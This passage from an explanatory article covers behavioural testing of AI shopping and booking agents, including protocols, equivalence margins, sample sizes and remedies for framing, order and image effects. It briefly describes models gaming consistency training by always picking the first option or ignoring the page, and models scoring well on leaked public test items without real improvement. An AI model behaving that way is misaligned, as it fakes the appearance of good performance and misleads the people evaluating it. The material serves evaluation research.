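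Cherep, Singh and Maes (2025) propose a similar approach, drawn from the behavioural sciences, in *Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*. They argue that most evaluations measure how well agents perform and neglect the process behind the results. They want researchers to observe agents, systematically change their surroundings and interpret what they do. Their research agenda includes inferring an agent's decision strategy from its sequence of actions and building environments that isolate differences in behaviour. A performance test of a booking agent checks whether it booked a suitable room, while a behavioural test also checks whether it would have booked the same room if the page had been arranged differently.

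ABxLab implements part of this. It works on a page's HTML, so researchers can experiment on an existing website without building a copy, according to the MIT Media Lab's project page.

### A test protocol

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an agent's bookings depend on how the Station words its cancellation rule. The room costs $180, and the rule says either "lose $20" or "get $160 back". A sound test would go like this:

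1. Fix the user's request, for example "Book a double room for tomorrow under $200 that I can cancel." Without a request, nobody can say which features are irrelevant. The researcher should also fix the model version, the reasoning setting and the form in which the agent receives the page.

2. Change one feature and leave the rest alone. Other cues slip in easily. When Cherep and colleagues prepared the products for ABxLab, they used a language model to remove those whose titles already contained phrases such as "top-rated", along with multipacks and bundles.

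3. Have people confirm that the versions are equivalent for this request. A reviewer might read "lose $20" as a fee on top of the $180, which would make the two wordings different offers. For their study of advice, Zhang and colleagues had two people review all 240 scenarios. The reviewers checked that both wordings described the same decision, facts and consequences, and that neither sounded more severe for some other reason. The researchers revised any scenario that failed and had it reviewed again.

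4. Balance positions, so that the Station comes first in half the runs of each version. This stops a position effect from looking like an effect of wording. The position effect is still there, so the researcher should report it separately.

5. Repeat identical inputs to find the noise floor. Zhang and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to zero. Even so, their models sometimes answered identical prompts differently.

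6. Estimate the shift in the Station's share of bookings, with a 95% interval.

7. Compare the interval with an equivalence margin chosen before seeing the results.

8. Run people on the same materials, showing each person only one version. The agent can pass or fail without this step, but nobody can say whether it shares or amplifies a human effect.

9. Check that the agent still responds to price and quality. If the Station's price rises by $30, its bookings should fall.

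An agent that chose at random would pass every test of invariance but fail the last check. GPT-4.1 Nano comes close to this in ABxLab. When ratings and prices matched, sales messages moved its choices by 0.0 points, but only because it nearly always bought the product it had viewed first. A test of messages that balances positions would not reveal this habit, because each product comes first half the time.

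### What the noise floor can and can't show

Zhang and colleagues found that answers differed 34% of the time between two wordings and 7% of the time between identical prompts. Comparing these rates works when a model's answers are fairly stable, but it can miss a large shift in a noisy agent.

Suppose an agent always books one of two hotels, and books the Station with probability p under one wording and q under the other. Two runs with different wordings disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two runs with the same wording disagree with probability 2p(1 − p) or 2q(1 − q), depending on the wording. Subtracting the average of the last two from the first leaves

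(p − q)².

The extra disagreement is therefore the square of the shift. If the agent books the Station 60% of the time under one wording and 45% under the other, two runs disagree 51% of the time when their wordings differ and 48.75% of the time when they share a wording. A shift of 15 percentage points adds only 2.25 points of disagreement, which a researcher could easily dismiss as noise. Comparing the two booking rates directly makes the shift much easier to see.

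### Why "no significant difference" isn't enough

Suppose the researcher has only 40 runs of each version, and the agent books the Station in 24 runs with one wording and 18 with the other. The estimated shift is 15 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −7 to 37. The difference isn't statistically significant because the interval includes zero. But the interval is so wide that the agent could be ignoring the wording or could be very easily swayed by it. With 100 runs per version and the same booking rates, the interval would run from about 1 to 29 and the difference would be significant.

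A careless researcher could therefore "prove" invariance by running a very small experiment.

Chandramouli and Gernand avoid this in their study of gain and loss wording by using three labels. A model is "swayed" if the gap between wordings is at least 10 points in either direction and its 95% interval excludes zero. It is "within threshold" only if the whole interval lies between −10 and 10. Anything else is "inconclusive". Of the 18 gaps measured after models had read information cards, ten were labelled swayed, two within threshold and six inconclusive, a result that a test with only the labels "significant" and "not significant" could not report.

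The students in the same study chose the safe option 4 points less often under gain wording than under loss wording after opening two or three cards (interval −18 to 12). After opening all four, they chose it 6 points more often under gain wording (interval −6 to 17). Neither gap is significant, but the intervals are too wide to show that the students were indifferent to the wording.

A model can also pass the test despite a statistically significant effect of wording. With four cards, GPT-4.1's gap was 4 points and its interval stayed within the threshold, ending at 9.4. A regression on all of the model's runs still found a statistically significant effect, which was probably real but small.

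### Choosing the margin

Chandramouli and Gernand acknowledge that their 10-point margin is a judgement. Of their 24 results, including those without cards, none would pass with a margin of 5 points, two pass with 10, and six would pass with 15. A researcher who chose the margin after seeing the results could therefore choose which results pass. Chandramouli and Gernand set their margin in an analysis plan written after an initial 360 runs but before the other 11,160.

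A sensible way to start deciding how large a shift is acceptable is to consider what the user stands to lose. If the Harbour is worth $10 more to the traveller than the Station, a shift of 10 percentage points towards the Station costs the traveller $1 per booking on average. For a choice between two medical treatments, a 10-point shift is probably far too large. The seller's gain also matters, because an extra 100 guests per thousand bookings gives a hotel good reason to reword its cancellation rule.

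### How many runs does a test need?

For n independent runs of each version, with the agent choosing the Station at a rate near p in both, the 95% interval extends about

1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)/n)

on either side of the observed gap. Even if the observed gap is exactly zero, this distance must be smaller than the margin ε for the agent to pass. That requires

n > 2p(1 − p) × (1.96/ε)².

With p at 50% and a margin of 10 points, the right-hand side is 0.5 × 19.6², or about 192.1, so the test needs 193 runs per version. Halving the margin requires about four times as many runs.

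These are minimums. Even an agent with no sensitivity will show a small gap by chance, and with 193 runs almost any gap pushes one end of the interval past 10. The last column of the table shows how many runs a perfectly invariant agent needs for an 80% chance of passing.

| Margin | Runs per version if the observed gap is zero | Runs per version for an 80% chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 86 | 234 |
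| 10 points | 193 | 526 |
| 5 points | 769 | 2,102 |

Testing invariance takes many tokens. The experiments in ABxLab used about 2.5 billion tokens for just over 80,000 trials, or roughly 31,000 per trial. At that rate, testing one cue on one page with 769 runs of each of two versions would take about 48 million tokens.

Fewer runs are enough when an agent almost always makes the same choice, because its results vary less. A test with a fixed number of runs therefore favors such agents over those whose choices are more evenly split. Chandramouli and Gernand used 120 runs per wording, so a model that chose the safe option about half the time would have had an interval of nearly ±13 points and couldn't have passed even with a gap of zero. Both passing results came from models that chose the safe option at least 96% of the time under both wordings.

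But by Huang's formula, those conditions also make an effect of wording hardest to detect. An agent can therefore pass a test made up of easy choices even if wording would sway it in close ones. A fair test should include pairs of hotels that the agent books about equally often.

### One page or many?

Running an agent a thousand times on one page gives a precise estimate for that page but doesn't show whether the result holds on others. Chandramouli and Gernand warn that their intervals mainly reflect variation between repeated runs of the same prompts, and that new scenarios might give different results. To account for this, Zhang and colleagues repeatedly drew 240 scenarios at random from their set, with replacement, and recalculated the result each time, so their interval also reflects differences between scenarios.

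Shifts can also cancel out in an average. If a wording adds 20 points to a hotel's bookings on half the pages and subtracts 20 on the other half, the average shift is zero, but the agent isn't invariant on any page. Even when shifts don't cancel out, the weights can change the result. In the comparison that weighted topics equally, GPT-4.1's gap with two cards was 11 points, which counts as swayed. In a comparison that weighted the original scenarios three times as heavily as their mirrored versions, the gap was 5 points and the model passed. Researchers should therefore choose the weights in advance and report the results page by page, or at least their spread.

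### Fixed test sets and searches

With a fixed set, such as the 1,500 configurations in ABxLab's main experiment, every agent faces the same changes. Researchers can use the set to compare models, retest a model after an update, and test people on the same materials.

A fixed set of test items misses any cue that its designers didn't think of. If the set is public, its items may also end up in training data, as the disease problem may have. A model could then learn to answer those items consistently without becoming more consistent on others.

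A search looks for the change that affects the agent most, as Cherep and colleagues did with pictures. Searches can find unsuspected weaknesses, and they resemble what a determined seller would do. They are less useful for describing ordinary pages, because nobody has optimised most of those against a particular model. They also take a lot of computation. The whole picture study made more than 1.8 million requests to models and generated over 125,000 images.

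A test that finds a small presentation effect doesn't rule out a larger one, because another search method might find it. For Qwen3-VL, the gap in choice rates between final and original pictures was 51 points when rival pictures competed, but 42 points when a critic guided the edits without comparing pictures, so testing with the critic alone would have underestimated the effect.

Searching through many changes and picking the one with the largest effect can also overstate that effect, because the result may be partly luck. If a researcher tries 48 changes that have no effect, with 50 runs each and a true booking rate of 50%, the most successful change will on average appear to raise bookings by about 16 percentage points. Researchers can correct for this by running the winning change again and counting only the new runs.

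A search also tends to drift from changing presentation to changing substance, because it selects whatever works. The picture search, for example, added fireplaces to hotels. People therefore need to check for equivalence after the search as well as before it.

The two methods work best together. A search can find a cue, such as twilight lighting, and a fixed set with new pictures can then measure how much that cue matters on average.

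### Putting probabilities in a standard form

One of the simplest remedies, which Zhang and colleagues call probability canonicalisation, has the most impressive figures. It replaces each gain or loss statement with a sentence that gives both probabilities, such as a 60% chance of a positive outcome and a 40% chance of not getting one. Zhang and colleagues compared this with telling the models to identify both probabilities and base their advice on them rather than on the phrasing. They used the same 32 scenarios as in their noise-floor test, with GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

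| Prompt | Recommendation changed | Flipped between yes and no | Extra risk reported under loss wording (1–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational wording | 34.2% | 0.52% | 0.363 |
| With the instruction | 22.8% | 1.56% | 0.154 |
| Both probabilities stated | 6.7% | 0.35% | −0.010 |

The instruction removed about a third of the changes, while the standard form removed four-fifths. The slight rise in reversals with the instruction may be due to chance, and Zhang and colleagues don't treat it as reliable.

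The 6.7% is about the same as the noise floor. The gain and loss versions both become the same standard sentence, so the model receives practically the same question twice, and the remaining changes are probably noise. Using the standard sentence protects the user from the difference between the two original wordings, but it doesn't make the model less sensitive to wording. The sentence still mentions success before failure, and that order could influence every answer in the same direction without showing up as inconsistency.

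Zhang and colleagues also point out that advice can be consistent and still be bad. Most of their scenarios have no correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether the advice improved.

The standard form has its own drawbacks. Real users don't write from a template, so an assistant would first have to find the probability in their message and restate it correctly. If it turned a 40% chance of failure into a 40% chance of success, the error would do more harm than the original wording. Restating also discards whatever the original phrasing revealed, such as a user's worry or a doctor's hint. An assistant could keep the original message as well, but then the old wording would still be in the model's input.

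### Evening out the pictures

Cherep and colleagues tried something similar for images. Before the choice, a model lists every important visual difference between the two pictures and writes instructions for editing them out without changing the building, product or person. They call this image normalisation and tested it with one pass and with three.

Three passes brought the models' choices closer to even than one pass did, but some of the advantage of the edited pictures remained. The effect on people was similar. In an experiment with 40 participants, three passes took away most of the edited pictures' advantage, according to the published estimates:

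| Task | People choosing the edited picture, before normalisation | After three passes |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 72% | 57% |
| Houses | 76% | 57% |
| Job candidates | 83% | 58% |
| Products | 66% | 50% |

A rate of 50% would mean that editing no longer gave a picture any advantage.

Normalisation also made the models' choices less consistent when the pictures swapped places. This may be because successful normalisation makes two pictures look more alike, so the model has less reason to prefer either and their order determines the choice more often. The user then gets a choice that depends less on lighting but more on which picture came first, so an agent would need to combine normalisation with some protection against order effects.

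The larger problem is that the method doesn't separate decoration from fact. For hotels, the prompt lists objects, features and decor among the things to even out. If the Harbour has a fireplace and the Station doesn't, the editor might delete the fireplace from the Harbour's picture or add one to the Station's. Similarity measurements suggest that something like this happens. Previously edited pictures became more like their originals, but previously unedited pictures became less like theirs and somewhat more like their rivals. A traveller who cares about the fireplace would be better off with the original photographs.

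Giving the agent structured data removes lighting as a cue, but when Allouah and colleagues did this, position still mattered and badges mattered more. Removing one cue doesn't guarantee that the agent will rely on price and quality instead.

### Asking in both orders

An agent choosing between two hotels can protect itself against order effects by comparing them twice, once in each order, and booking one only if it picks the same hotel both times. Since it always sees both orders, the booking site's ranking can't affect the outcome.

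Asking in both orders can leave the agent without a decision. Suppose an agent books the Station 60% of the time when it comes first and 45% when it comes second. If the two answers are independent, they agree on the Station in 0.60 × 0.45 = 27% of cases and on the Harbour in 0.40 × 0.55 = 22%. In the other 51%, they disagree. The picture study could leave out pairs on which the two answers disagreed, but an agent that has to book a room needs another rule, such as taking the cheaper hotel or asking the traveller. The disagreement can be useful, because it is a sign that the choice is close.

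An agent can compare two hotels in both orders with only two readings. Eight hotels have 40,320 possible orders, so it can't try them all. It could rotate the list so that each hotel appears in each place once, which takes eight readings, but this wouldn't cover every combination of neighbours. Changing the order also doesn't address the effects of wording, pictures or badges, which stay the same in every reading.

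### Rewording the question and revising the answer

Lim, Kim and Whang (2026), in *DeFrame*, have the model look at a question from both sides before it commits itself. The method takes four calls to the model:

1. The model answers the question as it stands.
2. It rewrites the question with the opposite wording, turning "Are men more rational than women?" into something like "Are women more emotional than men?"
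3. It uses both versions to write a short guideline for answering fairly and consistently.
4. It revises its first answer in line with the guideline.

DeFrame targets social bias. In its main benchmark, BBQ, a model is given a situation involving two people from different groups and must answer a question, such as which of them did something wrong. Lim and colleagues used only the questions that leave out the key facts, so the right answer is always "unknown". They scored how far the answers followed stereotypes and compared the scores for negative questions with those for neutral or positive ones. Across eight small open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, DeFrame cut the difference in scores between the two wordings by 92% and overall bias by 93%.

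The results for a single model, Llama 3.1 8B, are more mixed. The table shows how much its scores differed between wordings as Lim and colleagues added each part of the method. The first three columns use BBQ's bias scale, and the last uses percentage points of harmful answers on another benchmark, DoNotAnswer.

| Method | Disability | Gender | Race | DoNotAnswer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.3 | 3.9 | 6.0 | 3.1 |
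| Revise the answer | 2.1 | 5.1 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| Revise with a guideline | 3.4 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| Full DeFrame | 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 1.7 |

The full method nearly eliminated the difference for disability but removed only about a third of it for gender. Simply asking the model to revise its answer made the gender difference larger. Lim and colleagues similarly found that other prompts designed to reduce bias often lowered average bias but left the difference between wordings in place.

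When the correct answer to every question is "unknown", a method that made a model reply "unknown" to everything would score perfectly on both measures. The coin-tossing agent poses the same problem, so a test of DeFrame on hotels would need some pairs in which one hotel is plainly better.

A booking agent could adapt the method by restating "lose $20" as "get $160 back" and reconsidering, but Lim and colleagues didn't test that kind of choice. The other remedies they compared needed one to three calls per question. On a page with 20 hotels, the extra calls would add up quickly, and the agent could get the refund rule wrong each time it restated it.

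### Telling the agent what the user wants

In ABxLab, when Cherep and colleagues gave agents a short user description saying that the user distrusts experts, the expert endorsement lost nearly all its effect. Adding such a description takes almost no work compared with editing images or making repeated calls.

But the agents treated the preferences in these user profiles as all-or-nothing. Telling an agent that the user is "on a tight budget" made price dominate, and a profile that played down ratings made price more influential even though it didn't mention price. Most people mean something milder. A traveller on a tight budget might happily pay $3 more for a hotel with much better reviews, but an agent that chooses on price alone would book the cheaper one.

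More precise instructions might help, such as "I'd pay up to $15 more for an extra point in the guest rating." Cherep and colleagues didn't test instructions like that, and few travellers could say how much they'd pay for an extra point.

Profiles also cover only the cues a user thinks to rule out, and users probably won't think to mention twilight photographs or the order of browser tabs. Some cues affect agents even when instructions rule them out. Position effects persisted when Allouah and colleagues told their agents to ignore position. More reasoning helps only partly, since it weakened some models' response to defaults but not to popularity labels.

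### Training for consistency

The remedies described so far don't change the model itself. A developer could instead train it on several versions of the same problem and reward it for giving the same answer to all of them. Hejabi and others published one such method in 2026, which needs no human-labelled answers. Zhang and colleagues mention this method but test only remedies that don't require retraining. Whether it would make a working shopping agent less susceptible to defaults, badges and pictures is an open question.

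If training worked, the agent wouldn't need extra calls or edited images for each booking. But the developer would need access to the model's weights and a large supply of equivalent versions to train on, and the model might stay sensitive to any cue missing from that supply.

Deciding which answer to reward is harder. If an agent books the Station on three versions of a page and the Harbour on the fourth, rewarding the majority answer teaches it to book the Station every time, which is a mistake if the first three versions all had a flattering photograph of the Station. An agent can also become consistent by always taking the first hotel it reads about, or by ignoring most of the page. A developer would therefore need to include pairs where the answer should change, such as the same hotel at $180 and at $280, and reward the agent for changing its answer.
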